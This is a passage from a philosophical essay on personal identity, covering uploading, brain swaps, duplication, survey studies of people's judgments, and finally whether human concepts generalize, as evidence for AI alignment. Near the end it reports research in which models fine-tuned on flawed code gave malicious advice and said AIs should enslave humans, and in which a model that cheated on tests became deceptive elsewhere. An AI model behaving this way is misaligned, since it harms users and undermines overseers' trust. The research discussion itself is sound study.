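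The argument has the same form as the heap paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. So the premise that each month's replacement is harmless may seem compelling at every step even if the conclusion is false. Chalmers recognizes this, and his better argument is a comparison with ordinary life, where the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years. If gradual replacement slowly kills Dave, he asks, why doesn't this natural replacement slowly kill us? This argument doesn't depend on adding up a hundred small steps, though the comparison is imperfect because the body mostly renews the molecules inside a neuron and leaves the neuron in place.

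Chalmers also argues from the stream of consciousness. If Dave stays awake during the procedure, his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, so there is a single stream from beginning to end. Chalmers thinks that if there is a single stream, the original person is still there. The move from moments to the whole is safer here than it was with grains of sand, because a stream with no gap at any point is unbroken. The argument also assumes that one stream can belong to only one person, which is doubtful.

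Once we accept that Dave survives gradual replacement over a hundred months, Chalmers suggests speeding it up. It is hard to see why replacing the neurons over several hours or minutes should be different in principle. At some speed, the clinic would replace such large pieces at once that Dave's stream of consciousness may break. But if he can survive a procedure lasting minutes, it seems odd that he should die in one lasting seconds. The limit of this series is replacing the whole brain in an instant. Chalmers allows that the limit might be different from everything before it. If it isn't, someone who accepts gradual uploading should accept instant uploading too.

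### Distance and speed

Wiley and Koene argue against the popular view that Dave would survive gradual replacement, but that scanning his brain and building a new one would leave him dead, with a copy in his place. They argue only that we have to treat the procedures alike, though they think people survive all of them. Someone who is sure that instant replacement kills could use the same reasoning to conclude that slow replacement does too.

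To make the comparison fair, they assume that the technicians use the scan to build a brain of artificial neurons that is identical, atom for atom, to the one gradual replacement would have produced. They then connect the two procedures through instant replacement, in which artificial neurons settle beside the biological ones and learn their functions. A master switch then makes all the artificial neurons take over at once.

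Instant replacement and scan-and-copy both move the brain's work to a new place, though scan-and-copy moves it much farther. Even an artificial neuron inside Dave's head sits ten to a hundred microns from the neuron whose work it takes over. If a jump of fifty microns preserves Dave and a jump of five meters doesn't, there must either be a distance at which he suddenly dies or a range over which the result is, say, 30 percent Dave and 70 percent somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both suggestions absurd when the resulting brains are exactly alike. They add that the tiny jumps in one head total hundreds of kilometers or more, but this proves little because no neuron's work moves that far, just as a stadium crowd doesn't travel to another city when everyone moves over by one seat.

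They use the same dilemma to connect instant replacement with slow replacement. If speed mattered to identity, there would have to be either a rate of replacement, in neurons per second, at which Dave suddenly dies or a range of rates at which he partly survives. Examining the finished brain could not reveal which speed the clinic had used, so they think it simpler to suppose that speed has nothing to do with identity.

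Wiley and Koene deny that their argument is just the heap paradox again. In the heap paradox, they say, everyone agrees that a mound of sand and a single grain are different, and the puzzle is only where the difference arises. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends of the series differ at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the resemblance refutes their argument. But they still infer that the ends are alike from the fact that no step between them seems to matter, and that inference is unreliable whether or not we already know about the ends. As Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, a chain of irrelevant differences may add up to a relevant one.

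### What happens to a car

Weber also thinks slow and sudden replacement differ in a relevant way, and that we rely on this difference whenever we talk about ordinary objects. If a garage replaces the parts of your car one by one over twenty years, you still have the same car. If the mechanics throw away every part one night and assemble the same model from new parts, you have a new car.

Wiley and Koene suspect that intuitions about speed merely reflect a human sense of what is fast. Weber answers that speed matters only because it usually indicates how much an object's earlier states contribute to its later ones. An object that persists helps cause its own later states. A ball, for example, is red this afternoon partly because it was red this morning. Philosophers call this immanent causation, because the causes lie within the object. Weber thinks that if a sculptor today put all the scattered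 matter of a lost Michelangelo statue back exactly where it had been, the result would be a replica, because too little of its condition would come from the statue's own earlier states.

A new part can contribute to immanent causation once it has worked in the object long enough to become one of its old parts. Weber illustrates this with an object that has a hundred parts, where a new part becomes old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 parts count as old after ten units. At five parts per unit, 85 do. At ten parts per unit, 70 do, although none of the original parts is left by then. If someone replaces all hundred at once, no parts count as old.

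Under gradual replacement, Dave's brain turns from biological to silicon over a hundred months, while instant replacement destroys his brain and puts another in its place. If Dave survives only as long as his brain does, he survives gradual replacement but not instant replacement. Many biological accounts also favor the gradual procedure, since it leaves the rest of the organism alone.

This makes a preference for gradual uploading reasonable, and Weber claims no more than that. But he stipulates the three units of time, and it isn't clear why an artificial neuron that works perfectly from the first millisecond should need time to settle in. The artificial neurons in instant replacement also learned their behavior from the biological ones, so the old brain helps cause the state of the new one, although the chain of causes doesn't stay inside one brain. That is a serious loss for someone who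 thinks the same brain must carry a person's psychology, but not for someone who thinks a radio signal to Mars could carry it.

Weber admits that his view leads back to the dilemma that there must be either a sharp boundary or a range of borderline cases between slow and sudden replacement. He thinks we already accept borderline cases for cars, and that borderline survival seems impossible in our own case only because we imagine it from the inside. We can't imagine having a borderline experience, but he doesn't think it follows that nobody could be a borderline survivor.

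### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit had already constructed a series whose ends clearly do differ, after beginning with two simpler ones. In his Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon changes more and more of a person's memories and character but leaves the body's matter in place. In his Physical Spectrum, the surgeon replaces more and more cells with exact duplicates, so the mind stays the same. Someone who thinks identity depends on the body can say that the person survives every case in the Psychological Spectrum, and someone who thinks it depends on the mind can say the same about the Physical Spectrum.

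The Combined Spectrum changes body and mind together. The surgeon replaces some of Parfit's cells with new ones modeled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at age thirty. The more cells he replaces, the more the patient resembles her in both respects. The percentages and details below are only illustrations.

| Cells replaced | Who wakes up | Is it Parfit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Parfit, with nothing changed | yes |
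| 1% | someone almost exactly like him, perhaps with a faint memory of a film set | surely |
| 30% | someone who remembers much of his life and some of hers | probably |
| 50% | someone with about half of each life and an unfamiliar face | ? |
| 70% | someone much like Garbo who remembers a little philosophy | probably not |
| 99% | someone almost exactly like Garbo | surely not |
| 100% | a replica of Garbo, made entirely of new matter | no |

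These are alternative operations that the surgeon might perform this morning, not stages of one long treatment. The difference matters because a man who slowly came to resemble Garbo over forty years would be linked to his younger self by overlapping memories and plans, while the last operation leaves no such links.

If this series has a sharp line, there is some number of cells that the surgeon could replace without killing Parfit, but replacing one more would kill him. We couldn't find the line by asking the patients, because those on either side of it would tell nearly the same story. An epistemicist can accept a line that nobody could find, and so can someone who believes that Parfit has an indivisible soul, which is either present in the patient or absent. One could avoid the line by claiming that the replica of Garbo is Parfit, but hardly anyone would believe that.

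Parfit called the question empty in the middle cases, meaning that it has no answer. Different precise definitions of "the same person" would put the line in different places. If you know which cells the surgeon replaced and how much of each life the patient remembers, you know everything that happened, and there is no further fact about whether Parfit woke up.

The Combined Spectrum therefore shows that, even for persons, we can't infer that a large change is harmless because the small changes that make it up are. But it doesn't show that Dave dies. His case is much closer to the Physical Spectrum, because his memories and character stay intact for the whole hundred months and only the material changes. If personal identity depends only on psychology, nothing relevant to it changes. If it also depends on having a living brain, the clinic removes something relevant every month, and Dave may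 spend several years as a borderline case.

### The planks in the warehouse

Most people think the repaired ship of Theseus is still the original ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone keeps the old planks and, once he has them all, reassembles them in their original order. The repaired ship has an unbroken history of repairs and voyages, while the reassembled ship has all the original wood. Either would seem a good candidate for the original if the other did not exist. The traveler's two replicas raised the same problem.

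So gradual replacement doesn't protect against duplication. Wiley and Koene also note that in-place replacement needn't destroy the original brain. Suppose Dave's clinic keeps each neuron alive after removing it, then reassembles them all in a new body.

If the replacement takes a hundred months, the reassembled man has a much weaker claim to be Dave than the man who went home after each monthly session. Some of the reassembled man's neurons stopped learning eight years before others did, and he might not have a single coherent memory. But if the clinic replaces all the neurons in an hour, the old ones all stop learning at nearly the same time, and both men remember that morning. If it replaces them in an instant, the reassembled man has Dave's brain, undamaged, in another body. Most people who think that Brown went where his cerebrum went would then say that Dave went where his brain went,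 and that the man with the silicon brain is the copy.

So speed seems to make a difference, at least when both men exist. This gives a pessimist about uploading a good argument, which Chalmers states for the case where a scanner leaves the original brain unharmed. The pessimist argues that if the digital Dave is not Dave while the biological one is alive, destroying the biological one should not turn the digital one into Dave. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer that Dave has divided, and that both men continue him equally well. He thinks a pessimist should answer the argument from gradual uploading by saying that the half-replaced brains are vital to passing identity along, and that instant uploading leaves them out. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is fairly confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

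### What would be in the computer

It is harder to say what Dave would have become after scan-and-copy uploading to an ordinary computer than after gradual replacement, which at least leaves an object in his skull to point to. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers whether uploaded persons would be nothing at all, immaterial souls, computers or parts of computers, patterns, or simulated objects, and finds problems with every option.

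If there are no persons, there is nobody to upload, but there is also nobody who survives a night's sleep. If Dave is a soul, it is hard to see why uploading would move his soul to a machine. Brenner raises a version of this objection to every account of what we are, because copying someone's mental states into a machine doesn't seem like the kind of process that would move a person there.

Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that Dave couldn't be the computer itself. Before the upload, Dave was at home and the computer was in its box, so they were two things, and loading a file can't make them one. If the right program turned the computer into a thinking person, and Dave moved into it as well, the machine would contain two people who both seemed to remember Dave's wedding, and neither could tell which of them had been there. For the same reasons, Dave couldn't be a chip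 inside the computer. This seems right for a machine that came from a factory in one piece. It is less convincing for gradual replacement if Weber is right, because the silicon brain would then be the same object that was once Dave's biological brain.

As with simulated diamond, the question is whether a simulation of something is a real instance of it. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like the computer case, so simulating a conscious system would produce real consciousness. Even if a simulation of Dave were conscious, though, it might not be Dave, just as an exact twin wouldn't be.

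The remaining possibility is a pattern, such as a program. Wiley and Koene compare a person to a book, which is the same book in every copy. This easily explains how Dave could be in a brain on Monday and in a computer on Tuesday. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object like this, and that a person could then have as many instances as a book has copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity assume instead that a mind is a particular thing. Dave's wife presumably assumes this too. She can lend a friend her copy of a novel and buy another, but she thinks of Dave as a particular person, not as a copy.

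Olson illustrates the difficulty with a story about two societies that own the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to life to attract visitors. The British society wants to question a replica about his work, because its members feel that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. Both would have to load the same information into the same sort of computer. If that is enough to revive Wittgenstein, the British society has no way to make a mere replica, and if it isn't, the Austrian society has no way to revive him. Parfit would probably have told them that the difference matters less than they suppose, since either way someone would wake up with Wittgenstein's memories and unfinished thoughts.

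## What people judge about copied, transplanted and uploaded persons

Parfit and Williams relied on how they expected readers to react to their stories. Researchers have since put similar stories to thousands of people, most of them Americans who answer online questionnaires for a small payment.

### Jane's debt

Asking people whether someone is "the same person" after an operation doesn't work well, because some will take it as a question about character. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues therefore also asked about debts and punishments in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (2023).

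In the first study, 289 people were told about J, who takes out a $10,000 loan and gets a speeding ticket just before an accident damages her brain. Surgeons replace the damaged tissue, and she wakes up having lost either her ability to swim or her moral conscience. People thought losing her conscience did much more to make her a different person than losing her ability to swim. But whichever she had lost, 87 percent said she still had to repay the loan and 92 percent said she still had to pay the ticket. Those who called her a different person probably meant only that her character had changed.

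In the next study, Jane borrows $2,000 and then crashes into Anne, and surgeons put each woman's brain into the other's head. The researchers asked 300 people which bank account should repay the loan. Of the 257 who didn't cancel the debt, 129 took all the money from the account Jane had before the operation, 53 took it all from Anne's, and the rest divided it. Protzko and colleagues conclude that half of these people thought the debt stayed with Jane's body. But people who think Jane moved to Anne's body with her brain would probably think she still owns her old account, so they would choose it too.

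A larger study avoided this problem, at least in its question about prison. The researchers recruited 1,500 adults who resembled the American population and told them about John, who has to pay a fine and go to prison for cheating on his taxes. Before his sentence starts, he and Adam are in a crash, and surgeons swap their brains. Participants decided how many months in prison to give "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and how many to give the other man. To check that participants understood the story, the researchers asked who would know John's PIN and who would remember his spouse's birthday, and 77 percent got both right. The table gives the first answers from that 77 percent.

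| Question | Only the man with John's brain | Only the man with John's body | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

Most of the other answers divided the thing between the two men. Protzko and colleagues therefore describe three groups, whom they call mind-followers, body-followers and splitters.

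If people were only deciding which man was John, the percentages should be similar in every row. But more than twice as many people said John's body should pay the fine as said it should go to prison. They may have thought that punishing a man who can't remember the crime is pointless, or that a bank can collect money more easily from somebody it recognizes. The researchers consider such practical reasons and reply that no single one would explain why all four questions produced the same three groups. That's a fair reply, but the differences between the rows suggest that the answers reflect more than beliefs about identity.

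The division seems to be related to people's other beliefs. In another sample of 1,500, people were more likely to judge that the person goes with the body if they believed in hidden essences. They agreed, for example, that someone who received a violent criminal's heart might become a little more violent. Describing the operation as a "body swap" instead of a "brain swap" had no consistent effect.

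The last study asked 679 ordinary participants and 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers directly which recovery room John was in. Forty percent of the professionals said he was with his body, compared with 32 percent of the ordinary participants. Protzko and colleagues suggest that people who enforce contracts for a living may prefer a criterion they can check. That would be a good reason for a bank to keep its records by body, but not a reason to think John is where his body is.

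### You will feel the pain

Changing the question can affect people's answers much more than changing "brain swap" to "body swap" does. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes two results from the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Mike Bruno, who asked people what it would take for a future person to be the same person as them. Over 70 percent mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality, and over 80 percent denied that someone with none of their memories could be them.

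Nichols and Bruno also used a version of Williams's second story. Participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would have to give them a series of painful shots. They overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain".

Both majorities are so large that many people would presumably give both answers. If so, they believe both that nobody without their memories could be them and that they would still feel the shots after losing their memories. The word "you" in the second question may have encouraged the second answer, as critics of Williams's story have said.

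Tierney and colleagues think people use two criteria, one based on psychological traits and another closer to the biological account, and that the topic determines which they apply. To test this, they had some participants read that a person's core characteristics change radically around college graduation, and others read that these characteristics stay fixed. They then asked 182 people to imagine having cheated on an exam. Those who had read about radical change thought they deserved less punishment for cheating a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. Another 132 people imagined a root canal in a week or a year, and what they had read made no detectable difference to their anxiety.

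The second result is weak evidence that people ignore their traits when they think about pain. With 132 people in four groups, the experiment might easily have missed a modest effect, and a change in one's character after college is much smaller than the loss of one's whole mind.

If the topic does select the criterion, the concept might still give a determinate answer to each question, and "the same person" would merely be ambiguous. Someone could say that she will feel the pain as an organism but won't survive as a personality, and no further question would remain. The problem arises when both criteria seem relevant to a single decision, such as whether to spend her savings on avoiding the shots.

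The same paper mentions an experiment closer to uploading. Lance Rips and colleagues told people about a robot that contained Jack's brain, and people tended to say the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories. This fits the psychological account, but the robot has Jack's living brain, which scan-and-copy uploading would destroy.

### A hug on Venus and a hug on Mars

In the stories about Jane and John, one person ends up with the old brain and another with the old body. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, instead used stories like that of Lefty and Righty, in which both men have an equal claim to being the original person. In their first experiment, Derek enters a teleporter on Earth to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A man steps out on each planet, and each woman hugs the man who arrives.

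The researchers gave this story to 50 people, and 70 percent said Derek had hugged both women. Another 50 read a version in which only the machine on Venus produced a man and a delivery person hugged the mother. Of these, 86 percent said Derek had hugged his wife and someone else had hugged his mother. So most people seem to accept that Derek survives ordinary teleportation, and that he can arrive in two places at once. But only 56 percent of the first group ticked both planets when asked where Derek was, so at least a few people who said he had hugged both women did not say he was in both places.

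People responded similarly to a story in which surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. Of its readers, 73 percent said he had hugged both women, and 51 percent said he was in both recovery rooms.

In four more experiments, Derek wants to wear his favorite outfit, but his shirt is on Venus and his pants are on Mars (in one version, he has to collect his two children instead). A man on each planet collects what is there and steps back into the teleporter, and a single man comes out on Earth with both. Between 70 and 80 percent of participants said that Derek had fetched both. It made no difference whether the two men spent a second or a week apart, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

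Weaver and Turri conclude that people don't follow a rule that one person can be in only one place at a time, and they think this counts against Parfit. Parfit imagined dividing his mind during a math exam to try two methods at once, and then reuniting it. He thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, partly because they soon came back together, but intolerable to say the same of two bodies at opposite ends of the Earth. But Derek, the character in Weaver and Turri's stories, also comes back together in all the stories about fetching things. In the two experiments where he didn't, only about half of the participants placed him in both locations, which is much weaker evidence against Parfit.

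### When the original is still there

De Freitas and Rips tested whether people who answer "both" mean it by asking 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive and the researchers described the scene from outside, 87 percent said that only the original was them, and 13 percent said both were. Most people would apparently agree with the dying man in the Branch-Line Case that the man on Mars is somebody else.

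This majority was easy to weaken. Some participants also read a description of waking up as the copy, looking back at the old body and feeling that they had just been there. Across all versions of the story, this description increased the share who identified with the copy from 6 to 33 percent, although it added no information about how the scientists had made the copy.

In another experiment, 176 people first imagined that the scientists had killed the original, and 32 percent said that they were the copy. Then they read that the scientists had revived the original, and the figure fell to 16 percent. Of those who had first chosen the copy, about a third kept their answer, 23 percent switched to the original and 41 percent switched to "both". Nozick's closest continuer view predicts a switch to the original, since the revived original continues the person more closely than the copy does.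 The people who switched seem to reject the premise that a third party's existence can't affect who someone is. But the more common switch, to "both", doesn't fit Nozick's view.

De Freitas and Rips also returned to the case where Derek arrives in two places and nobody remains at home. They expected fewer people to say "both" after seeing the practical consequences. When asked who Derek was, 62 percent of participants chose both men. Other participants read that the two men went back to Derek's house that evening, and were asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife. Of these, 57 percent chose both, so most people who accepted that both men were Derek apparently also accepted both as her husband. The paper reports a statistically significant effect from a model that compares each answer with a baseline answer, but in groups of about 135 people, a five-point difference could easily be due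 to chance.

The last experiment asked people to imagine arriving at two houses themselves. Only 26 percent of those who tried to picture both houses said they had imagined being two consciousnesses at once. The others pictured something like a split screen, or a single mind switching back and forth. De Freitas and Rips take this as evidence that people can't really represent themselves as two. But if a traveler did become two men, neither would see both houses, so people who fail to imagine seeing both at once may be leaving out nothing that would happen. A more basic problem with the data is that the researchers excluded 91 of their 299 recruits, who couldn't say whether the story had been about plane travel, teleportation or farming.

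### Dividing $100,000

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, studied which parts of a person matter most when one person becomes two. Their 704 participants imagined an accident in hyperspace that would replace them with two people. For example, one might get the participant's memories and friends, while the other got the participant's body, personality and possessions. Each person's remaining characteristics came from a stranger. Participants had to divide $100,000 of insurance money between the two before the accident was over.

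Participants gave more money to whoever would have their memories, and more to whoever would have their personality. Body, friends and possessions had no significant effect on how much they gave, although some participants rated their body or friends as important when asked directly. This is surprising because many people in the brain-swap studies judged that the person went with the body. Perhaps people think differently about their own future than about who should pay a stranger's fine.

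The most common choice was to give each person half. Participants tended to favor a person who would have both the memories and the personality, but when the accident split these between two people, more than half divided the money about equally. Some may have thought they would be both people, but others were probably just being fair. Woike and colleagues point out that many people also give away half the money in experiments where the other person is plainly someone else. They therefore ran a second study, with 821 people, that used an all-or-nothing decision about an inheritance instead, and memory and personality again mattered most.

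They also asked the first group whether they would be two people after the accident. Some agreed strongly and a larger number disagreed strongly, so the average answer, which was close to the middle of the scale, does not show that most people were unsure. One cluster of participants tended to agree both that they would no longer exist and that they would be two people.

### Ships, icebergs and hamsters

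People give similar answers about things other than persons. Weaver and Turri report that in experiments by Rips and colleagues, many people said that both animals that came out of a duplicating machine were the original. De Freitas and Rips report that when an iceberg split in two, up to half of people said that both pieces were the original iceberg. These results make it less likely that people say "both" about Derek only because of unusual beliefs about minds or souls.

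De Freitas and Rips also summarize work on the ship of Theseus. When Rose and colleagues asked which ship was the original, about half chose the repaired ship and half chose the one rebuilt from the old planks. But that study didn't offer "both" as an answer. When Marchak and Hall offered that option, most people chose the ship with the old parts. Marchak and Hall also found that some people understood "Theseus's ship" to mean any ship that Theseus owns, which could apply to two ships at once. So some of the disagreement may arise because people understand the question differently.

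With living things, people seem to care more about continuity than about the original parts. Woike and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children as young as seven chose an organism whose parts had gradually been replaced, rather than one made of the old parts, as the original. In a study by Finlay and Starmans, a man received brain tissue from a dead donor. A majority agreed that his identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but there was no majority at 75 percent. This suggests that Dave's neighbors would go on calling him Dave for most of his hundred months, but it doesn't show that they would be right, or that they would say the same about silicon.

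Children also distinguish between copying a body and copying a mind. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom staged the duplication of a hamster, and Woike and colleagues report that the children expected the copy to share more of the original's bodily properties than its mental ones. If the hamster had a name, they were even less likely to expect the copy to have its memories. The name seems to have made them think of the hamster as a particular individual, rather than just as a member of its kind.

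### Majorities, splits and reversals

People can disagree about a question that has an answer. In the sixteenth century, Arnaud du Tilh impersonated Martin Guerre and lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years. Several villagers said he was Guerre, but the real Guerre's return showed that he wasn't. The villagers lacked evidence, whereas the people who read about John and Adam knew exactly what the surgeons had done. The readers' disagreement is therefore better evidence that the question has no answer. It still isn't proof, because people with the same information can disagree when one of them has made a mistake, as when two clerks add up the same figures and get different totals.

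Both groups may also be right, because they may have slightly different concepts. If body-followers use "John" for whoever has John's body and mind-followers use it for whoever has his mind, then each group correctly answers its own question. Nozick went further, suggesting that how a person weighs body, memory and so on helps determine which later person he actually is. As Woike and colleagues quote him, people could give different answers about the same case, "each answer correct". The wife at the spaceport would then have to find out what her husband had thought most important about himself, which he may never have considered.

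A large majority doesn't prove that there is an answer either. When only one machine worked, 86 percent of participants thought it was Derek who hugged his wife on Venus. The concept of a person may already cover teleportation, but Weaver and Turri worried that *Star Trek* and similar fiction had trained people to accept such stories. If the best-known television series had shown the teleporter killing people and making copies, perhaps 86 percent would have said that Derek was dead. Wilson's Druids would also have agreed almost unanimously about whether the bomber was a bird, but their answer would have depended on where they first saw it.

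The most relevant evidence comes from people who change their answer without learning anything new. People who deny that they could survive without their memories, but then expect to feel the shots, don't seem to have a settled rule for such cases. But the people who gave up the copy after the scientists revived the original had learned a new fact, so they may have been applying Nozick's rule consistently. Even a reversal without new information could be a mistake that the person would correct on seeing both answers side by side.

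A questionnaire could test this by showing people their conflicting answers and asking which they would take back. It could also ask whether someone who gave the other answer would be wrong. If a respondent says that John is in the west recovery room, but that it would be just as reasonable to say he is in the east one, he is treating both as admissible ways of making "John" precise. We would learn more about indeterminacy from even one such reply than from a survey that split people evenly.

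## Whether human concepts hold on to their objects only in familiar conditions

Some alignment researchers cite humans as the best evidence that a mind can keep track of what it values, and Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued this at length in 2022. People may seem a poor example when they contradict themselves about copies and brain swaps. Whether Turner and Pope are right depends on how well human concepts still apply when conditions change.

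### Minds that already care about dogs

Turner and Pope responded to Arbital's article on ontology identification, which moves quickly from the goal of making diamonds to technical ideas for how AIXI could find diamonds in its hypotheses. They compared this to telling someone who has lost a phone to look at one particular latitude and longitude. The phone might be there, but nobody has given a reason to start there. They suggested starting with minds that already care about diamonds, as some people do, or about dogs, as many more do.

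Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some people value things outside their own minds, such as diamonds or dogs, and not just the experiences those things give them.
2. They go on valuing the same things when their picture of the world changes.
3. Some real mechanism in the brain, and in how it learns, makes them do this.
4. So at least one kind of mind does what ontology identification asks, and we could learn how by studying it.

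If the first two premises are true, the third is too, because everything people do has some cause. Turner and Pope rely on it heavily. They imagine an alien who says that its species solved alignment but has forgotten how, and who leaves behind billions of working examples made of protein. Alignment researchers would presumably want to study how these work first. By contrast, there may be no neat way to make AIXI care about diamonds.

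One reader objected to the first premise because he knew nobody who valued diamonds as chemists define them. He thought people want them as symbols of wealth, largely because of clever marketing. Turner answered that he had introspected and found a weak attraction to acquiring diamonds. This doesn't quite meet the objection, since Clara could have said the same in 1940 without knowing whether she wanted crystallized carbon. Another reader gave a better answer, that the argument works as well with people or dogs as with diamonds. The mother who refuses a lifetime of fake messages from her son does seem to value something outside her mind.

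Turner later added a note clarifying the argument he and Pope had made. They objected that Arbital's article had jumped to ontology identification without enough evidence. They accepted that there could be good reasons to work on it, although Turner finds it unattractive on other grounds. They also weren't arguing that an AI will probably come to love people because people come to love dogs. They wanted to understand the mechanism well enough to build a mind that cares about diamonds or, if they preferred, one that presses green buttons forever.

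Turner asserts the second premise in the discussion under the post, where he says some mechanism explains why humans handle changes of ontology well. But it isn't obvious that humans handle them well.

### Keeping the old picture

In 2012 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about ethics and decision theory, described a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal is defined in terms of its model of the world, which contains coins, sofas and pets. A prankster then replaces that model with modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal requires a list of objects with shapes and colors, which the new model doesn't provide.

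Physics students don't crash, according to Wei Dai, because they never replace their everyday model of the world with particle physics. In the everyday model, the world consists of oneself, other people and mindless matter, and a person's pain is almost a label attached to that person. Particle physics has no such labels. Students who learn it keep the everyday model and use physics when it helps them predict something. A nurse may use her knowledge of how X-rays damage DNA to decide how often to scan a patient, but she still cares about the patient and his pain. She never has to work out which movements of particles amount to the pain or to the patient.

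Wei Dai thinks this is rather clever. But if he is right, people go on valuing the same things because they have not moved their values into the new ontology at all, which is a disappointing reason for the second premise to be true. An engineer who copied this approach would build an agent with two models of the world and a goal defined in the older one. Such an agent might be worth building, but it would work only as long as the older model described the world well enough.

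He doubts that the human version can be extended to a future in which people have minds of unfamiliar design, run in huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. He also raises the possibility that no solution exists. One of his readers gave the example of a man who makes a thousand copies of himself before an election, when we want to give everyone's views equal weight. The everyday model has one place for each person, which was enough when each person had one body, but it has no rule for how many places the man and his copies should get.

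Wei Dai also disputes LessWrong's example of the believer who loses faith in God. He doesn't think this is much of an ontological crisis, because a world of gods, people and matter becomes the same world with the number of gods set to zero. If so, the best-known human crises are weaker tests of the second premise than they seem. A reader disagreed, arguing that discovering something doesn't exist is harder than discovering it isn't fundamental. That seems true of someone who has organized her life around pleasing God. She can't do what the nurse does, because her old model no longer contains what she cared about.

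Another reader saw no crisis and said that learning apples consist of atoms had not made them any harder to eat.

He was right about apples, because atomic theory changed only how people explain them. What grows on the tree is still round, tastes sweet and contains pips, so nobody has had to decide which of these features makes it an apple. A teleporter might not change anyone's theory of what people consist of, but it would separate a man's memories from his body, which had always gone together. Turner and Pope can fairly point out that people have coped well with new theories. But people have had much less practice with cases where familiar features separate, and the surveys about copying suggest that they don't judge such cases very consistently.

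### Ten years of evenings

Suppose Ava has had a dog called Rex for ten years. Her experience fits at least three concepts of him. "Rex" could mean one particular animal, any dog with his genes, or whatever greets her at the door the way he does. The table shows what would count as Rex under each concept.

| Case | This particular animal | Any dog with his genes | Whatever greets her as he does |
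|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening so far | yes | yes | yes |
| A stroke leaves him unable to recognize her | yes | yes | no |
| A company sells her a cloned puppy | no | yes | no |
| An engineer builds a robot with his looks and habits | no | no | yes |

Ten years of evenings couldn't have taught Ava one of these concepts rather than another, because all three fit every evening equally well. If she has one of them, it must be because of something she brought to the experience. She may well have brought a disposition to treat a named pet as an individual. People seem to have this disposition, and most owners would reject the robot at once. A learner's dispositions can determine which concept she acquires when the evidence fits several equally well, but they may not lead everyone to the same concept, or to any concept until a case comes up.

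Machine learning researchers can observe this in trained systems. They call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, because both goals fitted the training. In the standard example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

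In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When later offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. Both "the line" and "the yellow thing" had correctly described the target throughout training. Jewelers were in a similar position with ruby and topaz before they had to decide whether color or structure determined what kind of stone something was.

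The designers rewarded the agent in the first game for the right thing, touching the coin, but in training, touching the coin and reaching the end always happened together. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often.

Later work found something similar in language models, where the candidates are broader than a coin and a wall. Jan Betley and colleagues, in research released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to some questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending harmful things to people who asked for advice and writing that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user request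 it for a computer security class. Giving flawed code to a user who doesn't know about the flaws fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", while writing it for a security class fits only the first.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a related result later in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also became more deceptive in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but was far less deceptive elsewhere. The model cheated in both cases, so what it learned from cheating must have depended on the context in which it cheated.

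These experiments show that a learner's perfect record in familiar conditions is compatible with several goals, and that we can infer little from its skill about which one it has. They don't show that Ava's concept of Rex is as shallow as "run to the right", because a person's experience is far richer than that of an agent in a platform game, and people can ask questions.

The human case is also harder to judge. Langosco and his colleagues could say that their agent had pursued the wrong goal because they knew they had meant it to pursue the coin. Nobody designed Ava's love of Rex, so nobody can look up which column of the table it was supposed to follow.

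One critic of Turner and Pope made a similar point about contraception. For most of history, people who had sex usually had children. Once contraception let them have sex without having children, many chose frequent sex and few children. The critic suspects that people surveyed before contraception would have been divided on whether this choice kept their old values or changed them. He thinks people look back at whichever values survived the change and call those their true values. He would agree that humans partly preserve and partly adjust their values when the world changes, but not that they maintain them.

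Turner replied that the desires for sex and for children probably grew out of different experiences. If he is right, each desire kept its object when the two separated. But much of the evidence that there were always two desires is that people separated them when they could, and the critic objects to reading the past in this way. People also responded differently once contraception was easy to get, with some still choosing large families and others choosing to have no children. Their grandparents, who had fewer choices, may have lived in much the same way whichever they would have preferred.

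### Philosophers on strange cases

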